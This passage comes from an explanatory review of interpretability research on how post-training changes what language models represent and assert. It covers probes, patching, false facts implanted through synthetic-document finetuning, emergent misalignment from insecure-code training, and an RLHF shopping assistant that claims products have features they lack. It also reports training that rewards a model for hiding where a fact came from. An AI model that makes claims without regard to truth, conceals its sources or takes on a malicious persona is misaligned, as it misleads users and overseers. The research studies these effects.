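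Probes detected authorship well in all six model families. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below 0, which is chance level. With an identical plain prompt, post-training lowered the answers' d′ by an average of 0.34, with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons. The size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts Laubrock tried.

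Negated statements showed the opposite pattern. Probes reached the highest measurable d′, 4.54, in every base model, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80 and those of Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, scored −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these answer scores to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly, so their scores could not rise.

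Post-training therefore made the models worse at using one kind of information and better at using another, although probes could find both kinds before and after. This is hard to explain as a single general change, such as greater honesty or caution.

### Early weights and later positions

The weights responsible were in the earlier layers, not near the output. Apertus has 32 layers, and on the textbook summaries its base version had a d′ of 0.43 and its fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers of the base model and the last 24 of the fine-tuned one had a d′ of 0.59. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers fine-tuned and the last 24 from the base model, had a d′ of −0.50. In OLMo 2, the change built up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated statements, layers 9 to 16 were the most important in both models.

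Some of these hybrids gave results outside the range of their two source models, so stitching can produce effects of its own. Hybrids behaved normally on a control task about diverse facts, but the models were good at that task. Their authorship judgments were close to guessing and easier to disturb. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using only the fine-tuned model's early layers did not produce it. The effect's location in the early layers is therefore less certain for authorship than the textbook results suggest.

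Laubrock then used patching to find where in the prompt the change acted. Like Du and colleagues, he swapped internal states between versions of a model, but he swapped the states for a whole stretch of the prompt at once. The table gives the d′ of the base model's answers when it received the fine-tuned model's states at layer 16, halfway through the network.

| Judgment and model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base with fine-tuned states at the text | Base with fine-tuned states after the text |
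|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | no clear change | −0.61 |
| Negation, Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | no clear change | 4.15 |
| Negation, OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 1.51 | 3.26 |

The authorship rows use textbook summaries, and the negation rows use 300 pairs of statements. In all four cases, the states at positions after the text alone transferred the whole change or more. The states at the positions of the text itself transferred nothing measurable in three cases and part of the change in the fourth. By the middle of the network, the two versions differed mainly in how the later positions had incorporated the text.

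A change in early layers can be a change of readout because those layers process every position, including the question and the words that lead to the answer. Training can change what these later positions collect from the text while the text's own states stay much the same. This change was late in the prompt, whereas the output-wrapper account describes a change late in the network.

Probes for authorship supported this picture. A probe moved from one version of a model to the other still worked well at the text positions, but at the last position its d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network, depending on the type of text. In four of the six families, even a probe trained on the assistant recovered less information there than in the base model for at least one type of text. Post-training had reorganised the representations at the last position, where the answer forms, and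 in some models it had also removed information.

### Where the encoding changed too

By layer 16, the later positions have already drawn on the text many times, so exchanging their states transfers everything they have collected, including the effects of any earlier change in the text's own states. Laubrock repeated the exchange at twelve different layers to look for such changes.

For authorship, he found no effect in OLMo 2 from replacing the base model's internal states at the text with the fine-tuned model's. In Apertus, the same swap moved the base model's score 22% to 46% of the way towards the fine-tuned model's at layers 2 to 12, and had no effect from layer 14 upwards. Part of the change in Apertus was therefore in how the model encodes the text, at least in the lower layers.

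For negated statements in OLMo 2, fine-tuning first changed how the network encoded the statement, and the corrected version then passed to later positions in the prompt. The states at the statement transferred 22% of the correction at layer 10, 82% at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. The states after the statement transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16.

Laubrock moved the statement ahead of the question, which had originally come first in the prompt. The statement's states still transferred 75% of the correction at layer 12. They can't have depended on a question the model had not yet received, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded negated statements, regardless of the question.

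The statement could still matter in models where it accounted for a smaller share of the correction. In Gemma 3 4B, the assistant's states for the statement transferred at most 19% of the correction to the base model, but putting the base model's states for the statement into the assistant removed almost all of it, reducing d′ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The assistant therefore needed the new encoding, even though that encoding was not enough to correct the base model. In Gemma 3 12B, the words before the statement carried 90% of the correction at layer 16, a third of the way up that deeper network.

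The probe fitted only to simple statements also improved after fine-tuning. On negated statements, which it had misclassified in the base models, its d′ rose from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus. One direction now worked, at least partly, for both kinds of statement, so the representation became more like a belief by the criterion Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity.

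### Teaching a new readout with 2,000 examples

These swaps show where a change lies, but not why it helps one judgment and harms another. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge who had written a text. Perhaps fine-tuning improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgment, and changes it haphazardly when they don't.

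His training experiment used about 2,000 labelled news texts to test whether examples can set the direction. Every run also included the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. The authorship labels were correct in one version and random in another. A third version used the same texts but asked an unrelated question about their topic, to control for practice at judging texts.

| Texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
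|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels changed the answers this much, but a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model's internal states at the text's tokens. This is probably because the model learned to use signs of AI writing that are valid in news but misleading in chat messages.

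Laubrock checked this message by message, using a probe fitted to the untouched base model's representations of news texts. When applied to the chats, the probe tended to get authorship backwards. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. The correctly trained models' answers also matched the probe's scores more closely than those of classifiers based on the words or letters of the news texts. Training apparently connected the answer to information that the base model already represented.

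This shows that a small amount of training can produce a readout change, but not that the developers' post-training did. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 assistant, whose developers used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights. Laubrock trained only small add-on matrices, a method that may itself favour shallow changes.

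### From authorship to beliefs about the world

When the network judges authorship, the evidence is in the prompt, whereas it has to retrieve what it knows about knuckles from its weights. The evidence about authorship is also mostly stylistic. On the chat messages, a classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so a successful probe may have detected long words and adjectives rather than anything like the thought "an AI wrote this".

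The authorship signal also doesn't meet the criteria for a belief-like representation. It isn't uniform, because the direction that works for news tends to fail on chats, and the models made little use of it in their answers. The experiments therefore show that post-training can change how a model uses information without changing much of the information itself, but not that a belief about authorship survived, because the models may never have had one.

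Negated statements are closer to beliefs about the world, but the difficulty with them was combining a known fact with the word "not". Fine-tuning did not have to change what the model represented about any city's location. The pianist's claim would need a different kind of correction, in which the network either changes whether it represents a claim as true or stops repeating a popular error that it already represents as false.

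The closest comparison is Laubrock's control task, which used plain statements about diverse facts. Post-training changed performance on this task only slightly (in OLMo 2, for example, d′ went from 1.79 to 1.84). The base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, so a better readout had little unused knowledge to recover. Popular myths may leave more room for improvement, as in the toy model, but none of these exchange experiments tested them.

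## Evidence from how models use and defend new claims

Experiments that swap internal states can show where an answer changes, but most of them measure only the answer to a direct question. A belief should affect much more than that. Someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F will set the oven to that temperature even if nobody mentions it, and will object to a recipe that lists 350°F. Researchers can test a model for the same pattern by implanting a false claim, then checking whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it and defends it when challenged.

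In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tests to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. For a dispositionalist, the behavioural tests come close to measuring belief itself. A representationalist will also want to know about the model's internal states, which Slocum and colleagues examined with probes.

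### How to implant a claim

They used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect |

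The cutoff is the date when the model's training text ends, so the model has read nothing that contradicts the last group. Each fact came with several paragraphs of background in which it was true. The background dealt with awkward consequences, such as whether a year would last as long under a different law of gravity.

Slocum and colleagues tried three methods on the 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.3. The simplest was a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. Another method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights directly to link a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to a new object, such as 450°F.

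The last method, synthetic document finetuning, imitates pretraining. A language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treat the false fact as true. The documents average about 500 tokens, for a total of about 20 million. The model under test then learns to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The implanted claim typically began to affect answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

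### Using a claim that nobody mentions

In three tests of the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and give a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The safety rules should depend on how hot the ovens get, while temperature matters to the budget only because it affects how long an oven lasts. Claude judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and unclear responses did not count.

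Models with a system prompt and models trained on documents both used the implanted claims widely, though they used the egregious ones less. The gravity claim even affected their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing of the weights mostly failed. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, so it can produce a shallower change than training on text does.

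When Slocum and colleagues replaced the 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one background story, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much less in tasks that depended on it indirectly. Two models can therefore give the same answer about a claim but differ greatly in how much they use it in other tasks.

The prompted models also used the claims, so use alone does not show belief. A model can work from a premise in its instructions without believing it. The robustness tests are meant to distinguish this from belief.

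### Defending a claim

In one of these tests, researchers warned the model that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters in August 2022 approved, by 52% to 48%, an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters actually rejected the amendment. Despite the warning, the model trained on documents repeated that it had passed, while the prompted model replied that voters had defeated it.

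In other tests, the model was asked to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim, or Claude argued against the claim over four turns. The trained models usually maintained all but the least plausible claims, while the prompted models often abandoned theirs. Asked to find the errors in a text reporting the amendment's passage, the Kansas model disputed a detail about whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

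Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs may have been deep, but Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they believe.

To test whether the trained models were only pretending, another comparison used a model told to pretend that the false fact was true. This model did well on direct questions, but it agreed with the false fact less when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning or when a wrong answer could cause real harm. The trained models were more consistent in such cases, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff.

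However, a belief should not survive every challenge. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models gave up many of their implanted claims. The original model accepted false accounts from a web search about as readily, even when it had previously held the correct belief. Since these models normally give way to apparent evidence, doing so is a poor sign that a belief was shallow.

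### Half-believing in inverse-cube gravity

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two objects falls with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Slocum and colleagues tested a model trained on documents that stated a false version of the law, in which the force would drop to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to criticise a text containing that law, it could identify the law as false.

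The request for criticism implied that the text contained an error. But the Kansas model received the same kind of request and did not find the implanted error, so the request alone can't explain why the gravity model recognised the false law. The gravity model must have kept enough knowledge of the real law to do so, and the request prompted it to use that knowledge. Models also did poorly on egregious claims when they had to choose between true and false accounts shown side by side.

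This model relies on the false law when it calculates and rejects it when it checks for errors, so it would be misleading to say simply that it believes the law or that it doesn't. A student who has memorized a wrong formula may likewise use it in an exam and then spot the mistake while marking someone else's paper. A report on such a model should list the situations in which it relies on the claim, because an average across all situations would hide the pattern.

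An ordinary assistant could likewise deny, when asked, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but still rely on that myth when estimating how many pianists develop arthritis. Direct questions like those in TruthfulQA would not reveal this.

### Probes of implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues also fitted a truth probe to 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted claims. In both the trained and the prompted models, the probe tended to classify the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Since the prompted models often dropped their claims under pressure, the probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from a premise adopted for one conversation.

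A stricter test looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 facts that the training had not touched. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The true implanted facts were meant to stop the probe from simply detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

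The probe classified most of the false facts as false, but it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The events after the cutoff are weak evidence of a changed belief, because the original model had no contrary information and already treated many of them as plausible. The three earlier events are more informative because they contradicted the model's training text, yet after the new training the method found no single direction that marked them as false.

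A probe that can distinguish implanted claims from others doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them either. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features for what is normal or conventional. It may have detected the tone of the documents that introduced a claim. A model could then believe an implanted claim as firmly as any other and still represent it differently.

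### From synthetic documents to post-training

These results show that training after pretraining can produce something close to a changed belief, at least for plausible claims. The update can also be small. When Slocum and colleagues restricted each weight matrix's update to rank one, the simplest possible form, the model still adopted the claims after ten passes through the documents.

Synthetic document finetuning should be more likely than ordinary post-training to change what a model believes. It trains the model to predict tens of thousands of whole documents about a world in which one claim is true, whereas a normal set of example dialogues may never mention that claim. Preference optimization can also succeed without making the model use the claim in other contexts.

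Training on invented conversations resembles post-training more closely than training on documents does. These conversations implanted claims as well as documents did when the model was trained to predict both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it was trained to predict only the assistant's words, as is usual. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also came to assert the false facts strongly after training on such conversations. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore change a belief if enough of the dialogues concerned it, but these experiments don't test preference optimization.

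The way training presents a claim also matters. Labeling every document as false at the top weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little effect on the others. Training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend did not implant the belief at all. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. That possibility also makes belief-depth tests useful for studying characters.

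Correcting a popular myth should be easier than implanting a belief in inverse-cube gravity. The probability the original model gave a false claim in a multiple-choice question was a good predictor of how well training implanted it, explaining close to 60% of the variation on most tests. A base model that has read medical articles about knuckles probably already gives the correction a fair probability, so training may need far fewer than 40,000 documents to make that answer behave like a belief.

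### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning normally needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any fact in a special tag as its own knowledge. They put a fact in the tag before each training document and trained the model to predict the document, which treated that fact as true. They then tested the model on facts it had never trained on.

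A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original Qwen3-8B's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote that it remembered this date and calculated an age of 28.

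These beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from training on a single fact. In one set of conversations, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained model asserted the tagged fact and kept to it in 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Model size may also matter. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly just following the tag.

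Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a state from the middle of the network into the words it makes most likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after the tag, where the model has read the fact but not yet the question, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

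This suggests a change in how the model processes the fact, not just a late change to the answer. But training also weakened the signal for false statements in a system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 words to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may partly have stopped flagging falsehoods in general. The lens also did not predict which facts the model would defend, as the rank correlation across facts was only 0.03.

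A further round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the fact and never mentioning its source. This raised belief rates on several tests and increased the share of facts that survived both rebuttals to 55%. However, the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned not to reveal where it got the fact.

They chose a learning rate at which the false belief appeared only when the fact was in the tag. This complicates a test from the toy model. In that test, removing the chat format brings back the old answer if post-training added a wrapper, but not if it changed the encoding. However, a network can also learn to encode a claim differently depending on what comes before it. The chat format's opening markers come before the user's words, so they could affect how the network encodes a statement about knuckles.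 If the old answer returns in plain text, the change depends on the format but may still be a change of encoding.

The comparison with chat format is imperfect because the tag contains the fact itself, while chat markers contain nothing about knuckles. For chat markers to have the same effect, training would have to store the new claim in the weights and make the model's use of it depend on the markers.

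Training a model on documents about one false fact seems to teach it that claim and also make it more likely to accept unfamiliar things in general, which may explain some apparent beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The average probability of "real" was 0.8% for the original model, 34% for models trained on documents about one false fact, and 12% for the model trained with the tag.

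### Claims that lose touch with beliefs

Training on human preferences with RLHF can change what a model asserts without a matching change in what it seems to believe. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants based on Llama 2 and Llama 3, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

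In each of 3,600 scenarios, a user wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or was not enough to tell. The table shows how often the Llama 3 assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
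| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the link between the information and the claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The value fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

To estimate what the model believed, they asked it a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the answer that the statement was true. Their Bullshit Index compares this probability, p, with the model's actual claim, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

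Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

But a higher index doesn't necessarily mean indifference. Suppose a model's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever p is above 0.5. The correlation is 0.87 and the index 0.13. If the model lowers that threshold to 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48, even though p still completely determines every claim. The model has only become more likely to claim a feature. The index would also rise if RLHF scrambled the model's beliefs and left its claims unchanged.

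The rates in the table help to separate these possibilities. The log-odds of claiming that the feature was there rose by 1.8 when it was present, 3.0 when it was unknown and 2.8 when it was absent. Much of the change is therefore a general shift towards yes, like the constant that the wrapper adds or subtracts in the toy model. The gap between "present" and "absent" also narrowed, from 4.0 to 3.0, which resembles a reweighting because the information had less influence on the claim.

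Liang and colleagues also plotted the model's claims against its elicited beliefs. After RLHF, the model asserted features much more often even where its multiple-choice answers gave them a low probability. This is better evidence than the index that the model's claims had diverged from its beliefs, provided that the multiple-choice answers measure those beliefs.

### Is multiple choice a fair measure of belief?

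A multiple-choice answer is also something the model says. It comes through the same final layers as any other answer, and post-training can change it. *Machine Bullshit* therefore compares two kinds of output, sales replies and multiple-choice answers. RLHF that rewards persuasive sales replies may leave the multiple-choice answers almost unchanged simply because they look so different from the training examples.

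The experiments with pretending show that a model can pass a multiple-choice test without believing the claim. The model that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend readily chose the false option, but abandoned it when it had to scrutinise its own reasoning. If the assistant picks "nothing in particular happens" from a list of possible effects of knuckle-cracking, that is also weak evidence of a belief.

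Irrelevant text can also change a model's multiple-choice answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. They then put 100 statements about made-up things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," before the question. In many cases, more than half of the models' earlier "true" answers about real facts changed.

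The models had probably not given up so many beliefs. After a page of nonsense, they may have taken the questions to be about an imaginary world, and statements about well-known fiction generally had less effect than unfamiliar inventions. Dies and colleagues also counted a move from "true" to "neither" as a withdrawal, although it is a milder change than a move to "false". Still, one multiple-choice question in one context can give a misleading picture of what a model believes.

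The method is more informative when its result disagrees with the model's other answers. If RLHF makes a model praise a feature that a product lacks, but the model still selects "absent" from a list, it must have kept the information in some usable form. Agreement would show much less, since training could have changed both answers without affecting anything else.

Even then, the shopping experiment, like Laubrock's authorship task, tests only beliefs based on evidence in the prompt. RLHF could affect stored knowledge differently.

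## Evidence from models playing characters

A language model that says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle, but few people would conclude that it had changed its mind. If the assistant is also a character, new answers after post-training may not mean that the model has changed its mind either. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave models characters with false or harmful views and looked for effects in the models' internal states.

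### Post-training as a choice among characters

According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short account for general readers, the Assistant is one of many characters that the network learned in pretraining. In this account, the base model's version of the Assistant is pure role-play, and replies after post-training still simulate what the character would say.

The strict, Bayesian version of the theory, which the toy model applied to the neighbour and the doctor, extends to any number of characters. Let k be a character, and let D be the training examples, each with a prompt x and a response y. Then

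P(k | D) ∝ P(k) · P(y₁ | x₁, k) · P(y₂ | x₂, k) · …

Here P(k) is the probability that the base model gives to character k, and each of the other terms is the probability that k would respond as the training example does. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they sum to one. The trained model then answers a new prompt with a mixture of characters:

P(y | x, D) = Σₖ P(k | D) · P(y | x, k)

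On this strict view, training changes how probable each character is but never P(y | x, k), which is what that character would say.

The formula also predicts that training on one subject can change answers on many others. Training an assistant to slip security flaws into code makes every character who would do that more probable, including malicious ones. Such training can lead a model to express a wish to harm people. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that the effect disappears if the user's prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. The responses are essentially the same, but a helpful character would also write insecure code on request, so the examples no longer favour a malicious one.

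Marks and colleagues, who find the strict view too strong, also allow that something other than the characters might pursue goals. At one end of the range they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is like an alien creature that has its own goals, and the Assistant is only its mask. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping the user engaged.

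One of their experiments counts against the strict view because it shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that isn't written in the Assistant's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the assistant a task it likes, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

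Some critics doubt that role-play is the right description of the Assistant. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, by a writer who has moved away from the role-play picture, discusses a debate between Chalmers and Jack Lindsey about whether the Assistant differs from a played character such as John F. Kennedy. One suggestion is that it does, because the Assistant has only ever been the network's own construct. We can check a portrayal of Kennedy against the real man's opinions, but there is no separate Assistant to check the network's version against, so it is harder to say that the network is only pretending to hold the Assistant's beliefs.

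A commenter on the forum where Marks and colleagues also published their essay asked what will happen to the theory as reinforcement learning grows to rival pretraining in scale. Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less useful, but they saw no sign of this in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

### Telling a model what it believes

If a network predicts what its character would say, it should reproduce the character's mistakes even when it has learned the correct information. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents that described a certain claim as false but believed by Qwen3. They then asked the model about the claim under several system prompts.

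For most of the harmless claims, which were mainly about obscure points of biochemistry, the model asserted the falsehood more often when prompted as Qwen than as Claude. This is a persona-conditional belief, a claim that the model treats as true when it writes as one character and not as another. The effect was much weaker for claims that could hurt the user, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model said that Qwen3 believed the claim, but the model did not assert the claim itself.

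They had thought a much stronger effect was plausible and consider the result negative overall. Even the positive part might have occurred because a model took "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate Qwen3. The prompt that openly asked for role-play produced the highest rate of false claims.

### What Darwin would have believed

This test measured only what the model said. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also used truth probes to see whether a character's beliefs affect what the network represents as true. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed and 120 false claims, on similar topics, that the character would have rejected. Darwin,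 for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Both sets are false, so if training moves one further towards "true" than the other, the character is the likely reason.

They gave models these characters in four ways. A system prompt could describe the character, or the prompt could include up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate 300 answers written in character. *Character training*, which was more thorough, started with a written description of the character's voice and worldview, used DPO to make the model prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

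The main model was the 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.3, so the results concern further training of an assistant, not the training that turns a base model into one. After persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 98% of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues then presented each claim as a user's message and recorded the model's internal state at the message's last token. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones 1. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of the claims the characters would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements the characters would have accepted scored 0.86.

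The fine-tuned model also gave up its character's beliefs easily. In one test, the researchers had the model assert a claim in character and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended only 14% of the false claims its character would have believed.

Good acting might partly explain why the model yielded to experts, since the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the whole difference, because the model defended 65% of the true statements its characters would have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character.

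Role-play did have some effect inside the network. When a system prompt introduced a character, the unscaled probe scores fell for every kind of statement, but by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected and only 0.91 for those the character would have believed. Another probe distinguished these two sets with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The network apparently represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true.

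### Three kinds of training compared

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. The trained model gave harmful answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions. They tested it on false statements in 13 categories, from denials of historical atrocities to plain factual errors.

| Training | Change in probe score | What the change measures | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
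|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise for the character's false beliefs | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | How much more those beliefs rose than matched falsehoods | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise for denial of atrocities and praise of their perpetrators | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures measure different things, so the table makes the ranking of the methods look neater than it is. The two ways of teaching a character can be compared more fairly by the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at a later layer. That gap was 0.201 after character training and close to zero after persona fine-tuning, so character training did have the larger effect on the network.

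In the row for emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers two categories of statement, while the percentages cover all 13. On plain factual errors, the probe score rose by only 0.01, but the model still often defended them. Much of its firmness therefore did not come from a change in how it represented the claims. It defended only 35% of true statements, so it had not simply stopped backing down, and it may have been playing a contrarian.

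Some of the statements behind the rise of 0.28 praise dictators as great leaders, and a higher score for those might reflect approval more than belief. But denials of well-documented killings are factual claims, and their score rose by 0.29.

Training can also rotate the truth direction, which makes scores harder to compare. The truth directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning and 0.58 for emergent misalignment, where 1 means the directions are identical. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed an even larger rise, so the new probe did not create the effect. For character training, the original probe showed a gap of only 0.04, or 0.39 after they reset its scale for the trained model. The character's beliefs moved towards "true" on every version of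 the measure, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

Character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era had rejected, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Persona fine-tuning did not clearly lower these scores.

Changes in the model's behaviour only partly matched changes in its representations, with mismatches in both directions. Character training and emergent misalignment made the model about equally ready to defend false claims, but the probe results suggest that emergent misalignment changed the model more deeply. In a control experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples as for emergent misalignment. The probe score for her false beliefs rose by 0.17, but the model defended only 3% of them. In the matching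 misaligned model, the score rose by 0.44 and the model defended 46% of the false claims.

A claim's probe score was only loosely related to whether the model defended the claim. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

### Conversations that reverse a probe

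A conversation can reverse a probe's verdict without changing any of the model's weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied the assistant version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and recorded its internal state at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they calculated

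margin = (probe score of the true answer) − (probe score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that the probe rates the true answer as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe on conversations in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few answers were reversed. The margin became negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. They therefore fitted a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that marked true answers in both.

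They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On basic science questions, the improved probe still rated the true answers as more factual by a clear margin, but on questions about chakras it now rated the false answers as more factual. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, although the "true" answers there are more open to dispute.

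Several results suggest that the model was following a role. Gemma had not written either conversation, so presenting the words as its own was enough to change its representations. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations flipped depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories changed the representations much less. When the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised what it had said about chakras, the margin for those questions partly recovered. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

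The conversation also changed the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". Steering results from short, neutral prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how the same feature works in a long conversation.

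### Why the two studies seem to disagree

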